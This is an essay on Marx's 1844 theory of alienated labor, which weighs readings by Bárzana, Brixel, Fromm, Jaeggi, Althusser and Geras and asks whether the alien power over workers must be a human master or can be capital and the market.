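Marx calls wage labor forced because workers need it to eat, even though nobody physically makes them take the job. His evidence is that people avoid such work "like the plague" as soon as no physical or other pressure makes them do it. This suggests asking whether people would stay in their jobs if they no longer needed the money. Many would quit, and on Marx's view their work was forced. His evidence doesn't apply to those who would stay, and he doesn't discuss them.

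Need alone can't be what makes work alien, though, or peasants who grow their own food would be alienated too. The philosopher Pascal Brixel, in *The Unity of Marx's Concept of Alienated Labor*, thinks Marx can't have held that view. He points to notes on James Mill from the same year, where Marx criticizes *Erwerbsarbeit*, or labor for an income. Peasants who hoe potatoes want the potatoes, but a man who packs boxes for a wage may not care whether anyone ever opens them, and would just as soon pack something else for the same money.

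Brixel calls this kind of motive "radically extrinsic" because it has nothing to do with what the work produces. He argues that it explains the other marks of alienated labor, including that the work is unfree and unfulfilling. In another article, Brixel (2023) argues that toil, which people do only because they need what it brings them, is unfree by nature, even under a kind employer.

### Whether a contented worker is alienated

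A violin restorer works for a dealer who pays her well. She is proud of her skill, looks forward to Mondays and would keep restoring violins even if she no longer needed the money. But the dealer owns the instruments, the workshop and her working hours. Whether her work is alienated depends on which of Marx's marks of alienation is essential.

For Bárzana, an activity is alienated if, and only if, it doesn't belong to the person who performs it. Wage labor never belongs to the worker, because the worker has sold it. Bárzana finds a model for this in Hegel, who held that people can sell only what is external to them. The restorer is therefore alienated, however much she loves her job. Bárzana thinks alienation often appears as suffering but isn't defined by it.

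Other readers have put experience first. In a passage quoted in Musto's *Alienation Redux*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm called alienation "a mode of experience in which the individual experiences himself as alien". The restorer has no such experience, so by that definition she isn't alienated. Musto criticizes Fromm for neglecting objective alienation. But Fromm didn't just accept people's own accounts of their experience. He thought clerks and salesmen were even more alienated than skilled manual workers, because they had to sell their smiles and opinions along with their time.

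Bárzana places Brixel among those who stress experience, but Brixel's test concerns what people work for, which can differ from how they feel. Someone who cares deeply about what he is making may still be miserable, and people who work only for their pay may be cheerful.

| Worker | Who owns the activity (Bárzana) | How the work feels (Fromm) | What the person works for (Brixel) |
|---|---|---|---|
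| The restorer, who loves the work and would do it without pay | Alienated | Not alienated | Not alienated |
| A cheerful packer who works only for his wage | Alienated | Not alienated | Alienated |
| A novelist who works for herself and feels like a stranger to her own writing, but cares about the book | Not alienated | Alienated | Not alienated |

Bárzana has two good arguments against relying on experience. First, if alienation were a matter of feeling, employers could cure it by turning tasks into games or offering yoga sessions, without giving up anything they had. Second, Marx says that the work is external to the worker and then that workers "therefore" deny themselves and feel unhappy, which makes unhappiness a result. Brixel reads the passage the same way and compares alienation to influenza, which causes fever and tiredness but isn't the same thing as either. If this comparison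 is right, the restorer might be alienated without having the feelings that alienation usually causes.

The text gives Bárzana less support on what the illness is. Marx first explains "external" by saying that the work doesn't belong to the worker's intrinsic nature, and he says only at the end of the passage that it belongs to someone else. A person can sell work that expresses her nature well, as the restorer seems to do. Marx plainly expected work that belongs to someone else to be foreign to the worker's nature too. In the notes on Mill, which Musto quotes, he says that under private property his work is "hateful to me, a torment". If many employees are happy in their work, he was wrong about that, even if the ownership definition is unaffected.

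*Theorising meaningful non-alienated labour (2024)* judges Marx's theory by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, roughly a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess or medicine. The article rejects the assumption that all paid work under capitalism is alienated, because many present-day jobs may lack the key characteristics of alienated labor that Marx listed. The restorer's job would be a good candidate, because her craft had standards long before her employer opened his shop, and she can meet them at work as well as in her own time.

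Bárzana accepts that we can at least imagine a society of happy wage workers, where alienation would no longer be an obvious evil. The reply is that the harm lies in a cycle. People who own neither materials nor products have only their activity to sell. They sell it to stay alive, and what they produce leaves them needing to sell it again. Nobody controls the whole process, and it continues whether or not individual workers enjoy their part in it.

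This is a serious complaint about an economy, but it changes the subject of Marx's second form of alienation, which was people's relation to their own work. The restorer may take part in a harmful economy even if nothing is wrong with her relation to her violins. If alienation requires a harmful separation, as in Leopold's definition, Bárzana still has to show what the restorer herself has lost.

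The best answer is that she has lost control over whether her good work continues. If the dealer decides that old violins no longer pay and tells her to varnish cheap new ones, she can do as he says or leave, but she can't keep the job she loved, because he owns everything it depended on. How much this harms her depends on what else she could do, just as the mill owner's power depended on whether the weaver had a farm to go back to. With her own tools and a few loyal customers, the restorer could be back at work on old violins within a month, but without them she will probably stay and varnish the new ones.

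## Species-being and other people

The restorer who stays to varnish cheap violins can still think about the work she would rather be doing. Marx believed that people differ from animals because they can consider and choose what they do, and he argued that wage labor turns this ability against them. He called the result alienation from "species-being", the third form of alienation in "Estranged Labour". He derived a fourth form from it, alienation from other people.

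"Species-being" translates *Gattungswesen*, a word Marx took from Feuerbach. The philosopher Allen Wood, in *Karl Marx* (2004), notes that it can mean an individual human, the nature that humans share, or humanity as a whole. Feuerbach had stressed that humans can think about their own kind. Marx adds that humans act on such knowledge. They learn what kinds of things there are, use what they learn to make new ones, and treat themselves as free to decide how to live.

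### How people and animals produce

Marx writes that an animal "is immediately one with its life activity". On his view, a swallow builds nests because it is a swallow, and it never considers whether to stop. A potter can ask herself whether to go on making pots, make them differently, or keep bees instead. Marx holds that her activity is free only because she can think about it and decide on it.

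Marx grants that bees, beavers and ants also build, but he says they make only what they or their young immediately need, and only by the standard of their own species, whereas "man produces universally". A carpenter can build a hive to suit bees, a stable to suit horses and a violin to suit the ear. He may also carve the stable door when neither horse nor rider needs it carved, which Marx calls forming objects by "the laws of beauty". Marx also claims that people truly produce only when they are free from physical need, which would exclude most of the farming and weaving in human history.

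People need much of the world outside them to work in so many ways. Marx calls nature "man's inorganic body". By "inorganic" he means only that it is not part of the human body itself, so the phrase covers plants and animals as well as stones and air. People need food and warmth from nature to stay alive, and they need its materials to make anything. They also study nature and turn it into art, which Marx describes as a kind of spiritual nourishment.

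An owner who controls land and materials therefore controls part of what workers need to act as humans can. An unemployed bricklayer knows how to build a house, a bridge or a bread oven, but he may have no land or bricks, while a swallow can still collect mud for its nest. In this way, Marx says, alienated labor turns humanity's "advantage over animals" into a disadvantage. The comparison with a body exaggerates the loss, since the bricklayer can work again as soon as someone hires him, but he does depend on other people's property to use his skill.

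### What animals can learn

Marx gives no evidence for his picture of animals, and later research supports only part of it. Beavers fit it well. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found in the 1960s that young beavers could build dams without having seen one, and that beavers piled sticks and mud near a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water.

Other animals find new ways of doing things and pass them on. On the Japanese island of Koshima in 1953, a young macaque began washing sweet potatoes before eating them, and much of her troop eventually picked up the habit. Some chimpanzee communities in West Africa crack nuts with stones, while others with access to both do not. Some animals also act on more than immediate need. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge reported that scrub jays stored food in the evening in a room where they had learned to expect no food the next morning.

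Bárzana repeats Marx's contrast, using a beaver as the example, but makes the more cautious claim that most animals mostly do not discover new properties in things that widen what they can do. This version holds up better. Archaeologists have dug up chimpanzee nut-cracking stones in Ivory Coast that are about 4,300 years old, and chimpanzees in the same forest still crack nuts with stones. People went from bronze tools to nuclear reactors in the same period. The difference is enormous but one of degree, and it owes a lot to people building on one another's discoveries.

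None of these findings shows whether a jay can ask itself if it wants to go on storing food. Marx's complaint about wage labor doesn't depend on the answer, because people who lost the chance to ask such a question would be losing something even if jays could ask it too. But if jays could ask it, a caged jay might also be alienated, and Marx's account doesn't allow for that.

### When work is only a means of staying alive

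For the worker, Marx writes, "life itself appears only as a means to life". He thinks workers can still reflect and choose, and that they can treat their activity as a mere means only because they are conscious beings. Bárzana develops this point by arguing that to sell her working hours, a person has to regard her own activity as something separate from herself that someone else could have. A horse can't make such a deal for itself, although a farmer can hire it out.

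Workers lose the chance to use this ability in the part of life that takes most of their energy. A weaver decides to take a job at the mill, but after that her opinion of what is worth making has no effect on what she makes. She spends most of her waking hours on an activity that matters to her only for what it pays.

The weaver also loses an experience Marx thought work could give people, that of seeing themselves in a world they have made. A bricklayer who had no say in the design of a street may feel no more connected to it than a passerby does. The weaver also no longer works as part of a shared undertaking. Clothing a city takes thousands of people, and Marx would call their combined work the productive life of the species, but to her it is a way to earn a wage.

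Here "species" has come to mean society, although Marx began with the ability to think in terms of kinds. Bárzana notices that Marx never explains the change and offers an explanation. On this account, an animal that follows its species' pattern is an example of that species and little else. People who know their own kind are less bound by such a pattern, so what they become depends on the society that raises them and that they help to maintain. For humans, then, the species is in practice a society. This explanation is reasonable and fits Marx's remark in the third manuscript that the individual "is the social being".

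If the loss lies in working only to survive, it doesn't affect every employee. It didn't affect the violin restorer, who would have done her old job unpaid.

### How people become strangers to one another

Marx gives alienation from other people only a few sentences, and he calls it "an immediate consequence" of the other forms. He reasons that people's relation to themselves becomes real only in their relations with others. A worker estranged from her own humanity will therefore be estranged from other people's too, and she will see them from her position as a worker. A weaver who thinks of weaving only as a way to survive may see the woman at the next loom as a rival for her job, and she may not think about the people who will wear the cloth.

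People's estrangement from each other doesn't follow from alienated labor as directly as Marx suggests. Women at neighboring looms often make friends or form a union, and Marx himself admired the fellowship among French socialist workers. His claim is more plausible if he means only the relations people have through production. Bárzana reads him this way and denies that he is describing loneliness. On this reading, people are estranged from each other because those who produce and those who own are different people.

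Marx thought estrangement could occur without an employer. In *Comments on James Mill*, notes he wrote in the first half of 1844, he finds it between two independent producers who trade. Mill, a British economist, had argued that people produce only because they want to have things, and that they make more than they can use only to exchange the rest. Marx accepts this as a description of life under private property and examines how it affects the people involved.

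Suppose a potter trades bowls for a farmer's grain. Her need for the grain gives her no claim on it, but it does give the farmer power over her, just as his need for bowls gives her power over him. She makes extra bowls with his needs in mind, but only to get his grain. Marx says their apparent cooperation rests on "mutual plundering", since each hopes to get the better of the other. If she told the farmer she was hungry, she would feel humiliated and he would think her impudent or mad. Marx concludes that the only language they both understand is that of their goods.

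Marx thinks money makes this worse because people's activity of supplying one another now seems to belong to a thing. He calls money "a real God" because it has power over whatever people can obtain only through it. As in his account of religion, people grow poorer as the mediator grows richer. Marx thinks credit only looks more humane because it involves one person trusting another. A rich man who lends to a poor man counts the borrower's character and working life as security for the loan, so for the lender the borrower's death is "the death of his capital".

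In the third of the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx writes that under private property everyone tries to create new needs in other people, to make them dependent and gain an "alien power" over them. Needs could connect people, but under private property the seller gains from making the buyer need more.

Wood adds that unemployed workers, besides lacking an income, learn that there is nothing useful for them to do and no place for them in society. Inuit seal hunters, Wood says, know at least as much about hardship as any wage laborer, but they don't know this kind of insecurity.

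### Producing for someone else's need

The notes on Mill also contain Marx's fullest description of work without alienation. Marx writes, "Let us suppose that we had carried out production as human beings," and describes four ways in which such work would affirm both the maker and the user. The cup example does not come from Marx.

| What Marx describes | A potter makes a cup for a neighbor with stiff hands |
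|---|---|
| The maker expresses her individuality and can see it in the product | She enjoys shaping the cup and recognizes her own way of working in it |
| The maker knows that she has met a human need | She sees him drink without spilling |
| The user recognizes the maker as completing his own nature | He finds that her skill has become part of his life, and he values her for it |
| The maker realizes her own communal nature by helping the other person live | By doing what she is good at, she has made it possible for him to have friends to tea again |

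Unlike the bowl the potter made for her own table, the cup meets her neighbor's need, and he appreciates it. Marx adds that the neighbor has to do something for the potter in the same spirit. Their products would then be "so many mirrors" in which people saw their own nature.

This kind of production is easiest to believe in when people know each other. A woman who works in an insulin factory will never meet most of the people who inject what she makes. She can know that she is meeting their needs, but they have never heard of her, so they can hardly confirm her in their "thought" and "love" in the way Marx hoped.

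Payment doesn't necessarily stop the potter from caring about his neighbor either. He may think just as much about the neighbor's hands when the neighbor buys the cup. Marx reached his bleak view of trade by adopting Mill's assumption that people produce only in order to have, but many people who sell things also want them to be good. His argument shows that a buyer can't count on the seller's care, because a bargain doesn't require it, but this doesn't rule out people who trade also working for one another.

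### The objection from human nature

Marx writes as if he knew what human nature is. Critics object that his charge against wage labor fails because it measures alienation against a fixed human nature that nobody can show exists. Stirner had already made a similar complaint about Feuerbach's "Man".

There is good evidence that Marx relied on some idea of human nature. He calls "free, conscious activity" the character of the human species and says alienated work is foreign to the worker's intrinsic nature. Leopold explains that, on an account like this, every form of alienation is indirectly a separation from human nature, because separation from human nature is what makes each form a problem. Wood agrees that the theory of alienation "rests on views of some sort about human nature".

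Bárzana counts Wood among those who find Marx's idea of human nature hard to justify. Wood proposes that people are alienated if they experience their lives as meaningless or themselves as worthless, or if only illusions keep them from feeling this way. He admits that this notion may be "too vague to serve as a useful tool" for criticizing society, but he keeps it because several generations of social thinkers have used it fruitfully. His definition also needs a standard, because nobody can say that a contented worker is living on illusions without some idea of what would make her life worthwhile.

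### Whether Marx changed his mind in 1845

Marx himself seems to criticize the idea of a human essence in his sixth thesis on Feuerbach, from 1845. He writes that the human essence "is no abstraction inherent in each single individual", and that in reality it is "the ensemble of the social relations". He complains that Feuerbach ignored history and imagined an isolated individual, so Feuerbach's human essence was only a "dumb generality" uniting many people.

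In *Marxism and Humanism* (1964), the French philosopher Louis Althusser took this as a sign that Marx had abandoned his earlier theory. According to Althusser, Marx at first thought that freedom and reason were the human essence and that the state should embody them. After the Prussian state disappointed him, he adopted Feuerbach's view of humans as communal beings and came to see history as the loss of their essence and revolution as its recovery. In 1845, he broke with "every theory that based history and politics on an essence of man". He began to explain societies through productive forces and relations of production, and he treated humanism as an ideology. Althusser means by this that humanism refers to real conditions but doesn't give people knowledge of them.

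Ten years later, Althusser conceded that he had explained this break too simply, as truth replacing error, but he still believed there had been one. The philosopher Lucien Sève (1974), in *Man in Marxist Theory*, also finds a break with the *Manuscripts*. He argues that Marx identified the social being with the individual in 1844, but from 1845 placed it outside individuals, in the productive forces, capital and social arrangements that each generation inherits. Bárzana sees much less change, because Marx had already warned in 1844 against setting up "society" as an abstraction opposed to the individual.

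Norman Geras, a political theorist, attacked Althusser's interpretation in *Marx and Human Nature*. Penguin Random House's online description of the book quotes him calling the belief that Marx's theory of history rules out human nature "an old fixation". McLellan's review, *Marx's Concept of Human Nature*, explains that Geras distinguishes three possible meanings of the sixth thesis. Marx may have meant that social relations influence human nature, that human nature shows itself in them, or that there is nothing to human nature apart from them. Only the last would support Althusser. For example, a child's surroundings determine which language she speaks, but humans still have a general ability to learn languages.

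McLellan thinks Geras proves his case about Marx, but he doubts some of the evidence. Geras cites a passage in *Capital* where Marx says that anyone who judges all human acts by their usefulness must first study "human nature in general" and then how each period has modified it. McLellan objects that Marx, who was criticizing the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, may only have been telling utilitarians what their own theory required. Wood supports Geras's main conclusion. He reads the sixth thesis as saying that people can't understand the human essence apart from social relations, which doesn't rule out that such an essence exists. He also points out that Marx still called wage laborers' lives "dehumanized" in his later work.

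On this evidence, Marx probably never gave up the idea of human nature altogether, although he came to rely on it less. Even if Althusser were right about 1845, the 1844 theory could still be true. Marx could have dropped it because other questions interested him more.

### Defending a shared human nature

Geras also argued that Marx was right to believe in human nature. This reply has the advantage of preserving the full force of Marx's criticism. If people need free and varied activity, they can lack it without knowing, so a cheerful packer may be alienated whatever he says about his job.

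This approach requires Geras to show which parts of human nature matter and why, beyond undisputed needs such as sleep. He suggests that people will generally be happier if they can take part in the broad range of activities that Marx thought characteristic of them, and he treats this as a factual claim that could be false. McLellan replies that happiness is not a neutral concept, because calling people happy already involves a judgment about what is good for them. Also, if most people would be happier with more varied work but the packer would not, the general claim doesn't show that anything is wrong with his life.

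Marx needs a reason for judging societies by free, conscious production rather than by some other human ability. The contrast with animals can't provide that reason, however well it describes the difference, because forging banknotes and running lotteries are also distinctively human.

### Jaeggi's account without a human essence

The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to save the concept of alienation by giving up the idea of a human essence. According to Haverkamp's *Reconstructing alienation*, she objects that earlier theories always assume something essentially "one's own" from which people can become estranged. She finds this assumption most clearly in Marx's idea of a species-being with "essential human powers". A theorist who relies on such powers can end up telling satisfied people that they are living the wrong kind of life.

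Jaeggi replaces the human essence with "appropriation", the process by which people make their actions, desires and social roles their own. She judges how someone comes to lead a life and does not prescribe what that life should contain. A nun and a racing driver can both be unalienated if they direct their own lives. When appropriation breaks down, people become alienated and relate to their lives as if those lives belonged to someone else.

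Frederick Neuhouser's review of the German edition, *Entfremdung*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the four cases at the center of Jaeggi's book. An academic feels that he has lost control of his life. A young professional can't identify with the roles he occupies. A feminist has desires that conflict with her view of herself, so she can't accept them as hers. The hero of Pascal Mercier's novel *Perlmann's Silence* has become indifferent to himself and the world. Each has a recognizable problem that Jaeggi can describe without saying what humans are for.

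Leopold questions whether Jaeggi has really avoided relying on human nature, since she still assumes that people can and should direct their own lives. He also doubts her appeal to modern culture, because it doesn't follow that self-direction is good just because modern culture values it. A member of a religious order that prizes obedience could ask why she should accept the modern standard, and Jaeggi would need an answer that doesn't depend on its popularity.

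Leopold's remaining doubt, taken from Haverkamp, is that Jaeggi looks for both the causes of alienation and its cures in what individuals think and feel, and says too little about how a society is organized. Neuhouser similarly objects that Jaeggi's approach could suggest that people should turn to psychology for help with alienation, and that she pays little attention to Marx's idea that a practice such as wage labor can alienate people whatever their state of mind. None of Jaeggi's four cases depends on who owns what a person makes. Her account explains what is wrong with the academic's life better than Marx's does, but it is less useful for understanding the weaver's.

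### Four forms that keep one another going

Bárzana also denies that Marx needs an ideal of human nature, but keeps the emphasis on labor. On this interpretation, Marx starts from a fact about the economy and asks what must already be true for it to be possible. As with the carpenter, workers lawfully lose their products only because they have already sold their activity. They could sell it only because humans can treat their own activity as something separate from themselves, and because other people own what the workers lack.

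Those owners hold their position because one group has cut another off from land and materials. The argument began with that separation, so the four forms make a circle, and none of them is the foundation. Each round of production leaves the workers without property and the owners with more of it, and draws in more people and more of nature, so Bárzana prefers to call the process a spiral. It is objectionable because it has run out of control, and one can see that without comparing it with an ideal human being.

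Some of the textual evidence is good. In 1843, Marx wrote to Ruge that he would not confront the world with "new doctrinaire principles". Bárzana also finds mistakes in a standard English translation that make Marx seem more committed to a fixed human nature than he was. The translators often rendered *menschliches Wesen*, "human essence", as "human nature". In places they misread *Betätigung*, which means putting something into action, as *Bestätigung*, "confirmation", which suggests that people are living up to a nature they already have. On Bárzana's reading, species-being is almost the opposite of a fixed nature, because humans are the species that can stop following its own pattern.

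This interpretation explains why alienation is so hard to end, and it brings the young Marx closer to *Capital*, which describes capital as a process that reproduces itself. It also avoids Jaeggi's focus on individual psychology. But it explains less well why alienation is bad. English also reproduces itself without anyone controlling it. People learn it, change it by speaking it and pass it on, and few of them want to bring it under communal control.

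The spiral of wage labor differs because people have to sell their working hours to survive and then have little say over how they spend them. Bárzana can call this a harm only by assuming that people have the capacity to direct their own activity and that it is bad for them when they can't use it. This view of human beings is much more modest than the one critics attribute to Marx, and it leaves people free to become very different from one another. But it is still a view about all people, and someone who rejected it could accept Bárzana's whole description of the spiral without seeing any harm in it.

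## Who the alien power is: Marx's argument that it must be human

Nobody is in charge of the spiral that Bárzana describes. Yet in "Estranged Labour", Marx argues that somebody must be in charge of the worker, and that "only man himself can be this alien power over man". Elsewhere in the same notebooks, he writes that an "inhuman power" rules everyone, including the capitalist. Whether he can hold both views depends on what he means by a power over someone, and whether every such power must belong to somebody.

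### The argument by elimination

Marx asks to whom the product belongs if it is alien to the worker and confronts him as a power. His answer comes down to four steps:

1. The work and its product belong to some being other than the worker.
2. That being is a god, nature or another human.
3. It is neither a god nor nature.
4. Therefore it is another human.

Marx admits that the gods look like a possible answer, since people in ancient Egypt, India and Mexico built temples in the service of gods, and the temples belonged to those gods. But he says that gods "on their own" were never the lords of labor, and neither was nature. He adds that it would be absurd for people to give up the enjoyment of their work to please such powers just as industry was mastering nature and making miracles unnecessary. This shows at most that industrial workers would be foolish to do so, and some of them might do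 it anyway. It also doesn't apply to the ancient Egyptians, who had no industry.

The argument depends more on a premise that Marx doesn't state. He says the alien being owns the labor and its product, is served by the work, and benefits from the result. He therefore assumes that a master of labor must be able to own, command and benefit. Nature can't do these things. A drought may starve a peasant, but it can't own his grain or tell him when to plant. A god could do all three if he existed, but Marx agreed with Feuerbach that gods exist only in people's minds, so the master must be human.

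Marx also relies on his earlier claim that people's relation to themselves becomes real only through their relations with others. He reasons that if a weaver experiences her work as unfree, she must be doing it under another person's command. He applies this even to religion, where people's estrangement from themselves appears in the relation between the layman and the priest.

An argument by elimination fails if it leaves out a candidate. Marx doesn't consider a company or a market, and in 1844 he had no reason to consider an AI system. He also doesn't explain why a power has to belong to anyone. Nobody owns the price of grain, for example, but it has a good deal of power over a potter who needs bread.

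### Owner, commander and beneficiary

Marx writes as if a single being owns the product, commands the work and benefits from it. In practice, different people or organizations can do these things.

| Product | Who owns it | Who commands the work | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temple | The god, according to the builders | Priests or a king | The priests, and worshippers who value the temple |
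| A slave's harvest | The slaveholder | The slaveholder, often through an overseer | The slaveholder |
| Cloth from a mill with many shareholders | The company | Managers | Shareholders, managers and others with a claim on its income |

The slave's harvest fits Marx's argument best because the slaveholder owns the grain, lives on the income and commands the slave. Suppose he dies and leaves the estate to his six-year-old daughter. She now owns the grain and lives on the income, but she is too young to command anyone, so a guardian runs the estate. Humans still rule the slave, but the three roles are now split between the daughter and the guardian.

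The temple is a harder case. Since Marx grants that it belonged to the god, he can't think that ownership alone makes someone the master of labor, so he needs the priests to command the work. But a mason who lives far from any priest might build a shrine because he fears the local god. Nobody orders him to build it or takes it from him. Marx could reply that the mason learned his fear from other people, who might punish him if he stopped being afraid. But even if the god's rule came from humans in this way, that wouldn't make any of them the mason's master.

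Marx knew that owners often leave it to others to give the orders. In "Profit of Capital", he copies Adam Smith's observation that the owners of large works may hand all the supervision to a "principal clerk". The clerk's salary has no regular relation to the capital he manages, while the owner does almost nothing and still expects a profit in proportion to his capital.

This separation goes further in a mill with thousands of shareholders. The cloth belongs to the company, which is not a human being. Its managers direct the weavers, and its shareholders receive dividends. A weaver whose pension fund holds some of the shares gains a little from her own work, but she still has to obey the manager.

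Marx could answer that humans still own the shares and do the managing. That is a fair defense of his conclusion that the alien power is human, but the weaver no longer has a single master whose gain matches her loss. Marx assumes such a match when he says that if work torments the worker, it must give someone else "satisfaction and pleasure". This doesn't follow, because a mill can exhaust its weavers while losing money and making its owner miserable too.

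### Private property as consequence and cause

After concluding that the master is human, Marx argues that workers produce the master's position as well as his goods. They keep him in the position of owner by doing work that belongs to him. Marx therefore calls private property the "necessary consequence" of alienated labor, although it appears to be the cause.

Marx compares this with religion. He says the gods were originally an effect of people's intellectual confusion, not its cause, but "later this relationship becomes reciprocal." People who have imagined a god may build him temples and teach their children to fear him, and the children are then confused because of the god. Likewise, the weavers' cloth paid for the mill's new looms, and because the owner has the looms, the weavers have to sell him another year's work.

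Critics can charge Marx with arguing in a circle. He opens "Estranged Labour" by saying he has presupposed private property. He explains the worker's dependence by other people's ownership of the materials and tools, and then derives private property from alienated labor. He himself criticizes the economists for assuming what they need to explain.

Bárzana accepts that the argument is circular but denies that the circle is vicious, because alienated labor and private property do in fact keep reproducing each other. Similarly, we can explain this year's wheat by last year's seed, and that seed by the previous harvest, without committing a fallacy.

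This answers the charge of bad logic, but Marx's words "originally" and "later" also suggest an order in time. Bárzana says Marx calls private property a consequence because it begins when one group expropriates another. But in that case some people must have taken land or materials before others worked for them, which reverses Marx's order.

The Marx scholar C. J. Arthur avoids this problem by distinguishing capital from older kinds of property. *C. J. Arthur on Marx and Hegel on Alienation* (Duquette) explains that Arthur accepts that land ownership may have come first in earlier societies and given landowners the power to exploit labor. Capital, by contrast, grows out of the value that wage workers produce. Smith (1989), in *Marx and Hegel Revisited*, a review of Arthur's book, calls the solution simple: labor alienates itself in capital and then has to serve it. Arthur's account makes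 sense of Marx's claim about capital, but it requires giving up Marx's idea that alienated labor explains the first private property.

Near the end of the manuscript, Marx asks how people came to alienate their labor. He says that putting the question in terms of labor "already contains its solution", but the text breaks off before he states the solution.

If workers keep reproducing the owner's position, getting rid of one owner won't free them, because someone else can take his place. Marx thought the position could survive even without an individual to fill it. The French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wanted everyone to receive equal wages. Marx objected that this would give everyone the same relation to their work that wage workers already had, with society as "an abstract capitalist" in place of an individual owner.

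### Passages in which things rule

Marx's editors report that in one sentence of "Estranged Labour" he wrote *Menschen* ("men") where they print *Mächte* ("powers"). The sentence says that workers relate to their product and their work as to something alien and hostile. *Menschen* may be only a slip of the pen, but other passages make clear that he sometimes thought of the alien power as a thing.

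One comes from "Rent of Land", a few pages earlier in the first of the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*. Marx says that on a feudal estate both the serf and the lord belonged to the land. The estate passed whole to the eldest son, so Marx writes that the land "inherits him". But the lord at least looked like the king of his estate. Respect and duty tied people to him, customs varied from one estate to the next, and he didn't try to get as much income as possible from the land.

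Once people buy and sell land like any other commodity, the owner's only connection to it is his money. Marx says the French proverb "There is no land without its lord" then gives way to another, "Money knows no master", which expresses "the complete domination of dead matter over man". As capital, land dominates the workers. It also dominates the proprietors, because competition ruins some of them and enriches others.

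A passage that Marx copied from Schulz shows how this happens in industry. Between 1820 and 1833, a Manchester manufacturer's gross profit on a piece of calico fell from four shillings and 1⅓ pence to one shilling and nine pence, so he had to sell more than twice as many pieces to earn the same total. His rivals were under the same pressure. Without any of them planning it, some branches of industry produced more than they could sell, and bankruptcies pushed some owners into the working class. Marx promises in the same chapter to explain the power of capital "over the capitalist himself", but no full explanation survives.

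Marx returns to the subject in "Human Requirements and Division of Labour", in the third manuscript. He says that under alienation, other people own what a person needs to live, and everything has also become something other than itself. In the end, he writes, all is under the sway of "inhuman power", and this "applies also to the capitalist".

Marx's example is the rich man who lives for pleasure. He sees his wealth only as his own power and hasn't yet experienced it as an alien power over him. But as industry grows and interest rates fall, his income shrinks, and he must either use up his fortune or become an industrialist. An industrialist also enjoys himself, but only as recreation. He accounts for the cost and spends no more than the business can earn back, so his pleasure is now subordinate to accumulating capital.

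Even two independent producers can create a power that neither controls. In the notes on Mill, Marx writes that when two property owners trade, "our own product has risen up against us", because each can get the other's goods only in exchange for his own. He thinks money completes this development, because the rule of one person over another becomes the rule of things over people. But he also says in these notes that the traders' shared bondage to the object is really a relation between people, that of master and slave.

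### Money as alienated ability

"The Power of Money", from the third of the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, describes how money, a thing, gives its owner powers he lacks as a person. Marx quotes lines from Goethe's *Faust* in which the devil Mephistopheles argues that a man who can pay for six stallions may count their strength as his own. Marx says money therefore gives a lame man twenty-four feet. Someone with a gift for study but no money can't study, while a rich man without the gift can. Marx concludes, "Money is the alienated ability of mankind."

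The abilities belong to everyone who will work for pay, such as coachmen, cooks and teachers. Together these workers can do almost anything, but only for people who can pay them. Feuerbach's believer can still be kind after crediting God with his kindness, but the student without money can't take up the studies he is suited for.

Marx says that the extent of money's power is the extent of its possessor's power, which makes the ruler a person again. But the lame man has his twenty-four feet only while he can pay for them. His power doesn't come from his character or talents, and if he loses his money, the power passes to whoever has the money next. Marx made a similar point earlier, in "Profit of Capital", where capitalists' power comes from owning capital and not from their personal qualities.

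### Owners who feel at ease

If capital has power over its owners, Marx needs to explain why so few of them complain. *The Holy Family* says that the propertied class and the working class "present the same human self-estrangement", but that the owners feel "at ease and strengthened" in it. They take the estrangement for their own power, and it gives them "the semblance of a human existence". Workers see their powerlessness in it and become indignant. This is why Marx expects workers to abolish private property and owners to defend it.

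A Manchester manufacturer in 1830 could have felt this way. He gave orders to hundreds of people and lived in a large house, so he had good reason to feel powerful. But his power over his weavers didn't extend to the market, where the falling price of calico decided whether he would still own the mill in five years. In Leopold's terms, he would be objectively alienated without being subjectively alienated.

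It is less clear what the owner has lost. Marx suggests an answer in a passage on saving. He writes that the less people eat, drink, buy books, go to the theater, love and sing, the more capital they pile up: "The less you *are*", the more you have. This extends the impoverishment claim to anyone who saves. It describes a miser well, and perhaps a small manufacturer who reinvests every shilling. But a very rich owner can buy books, go to the theater and still add to his capital every year.

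"Estranged Labour" breaks off just as Marx is about to turn to the owner's side. In its last lines, he writes that alienation is an activity in the worker but a state in the non-worker. He adds that the non-worker does to the worker everything the worker does to himself, but doesn't do the same to himself. An employer makes a weaver wear herself out at the loom, for example, but doesn't wear himself out there. Marx evidently didn't think their lives were equally hard just because both were alienated.

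### How persons and things might rule together

The simplest way to reconcile the passages is to treat the rule of things as a figure of speech for the rule of persons, but Marx would then have to give up his claim that an inhuman power rules the capitalist too. His description of a poor family's cellar in "Human Requirements" supports this reading. He calls the dwelling an "alien power", then explains that it is the house of a stranger who watches the tenant and throws him out if he doesn't pay. The cellar has no power apart from the landlord's. No one has this kind of power over the calico manufacturer. His rivals limit what he can charge, but none of them owns his mill or gives him orders, and the same falling price hurts them all.

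Another solution is that the ruler changed over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leopold notes that Marx sometimes contrasts earlier periods, when persons ruled persons, with capitalist society, where things rule persons and capital has replaced the feudal lord. The rule of things would then be a case of fetishism. "Rent of Land" and the notes on Mill both describe such a change. But if persons ruled only in the past, the argument by elimination holds for serfs but not for the wage workers Marx was writing about. He can't simply have changed his mind, either, because "Rent of Land" ends on page 21 of the first manuscript and the argument by elimination comes on page 25.

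Marx might instead mean that capital rules through its owners. The weaver has a human master, who owns the cloth, commands her work and usually profits from it. Competition limits which commands he can give if he wants to stay in business. This reading fits Marx's remark that the capitalist has power only as an owner of capital. But it requires Marx to narrow his conclusion to the claim that only a human can be the master of labor in his sense, which leaves open that the master may be subject to another power that owns nothing and gives no orders.

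This reading can also excuse too much. An owner who cuts wages may say that competition forced him to, and sometimes that will be false. In the loom example, the owner spent 20 on himself and could have used part of it to raise wages. Marx lists ways capitalists escape competition, including monopolies and manufacturing secrets. An owner with a secret dye can charge more than his rivals and has more choice about how to treat his weavers, so more of the power over them is his own.

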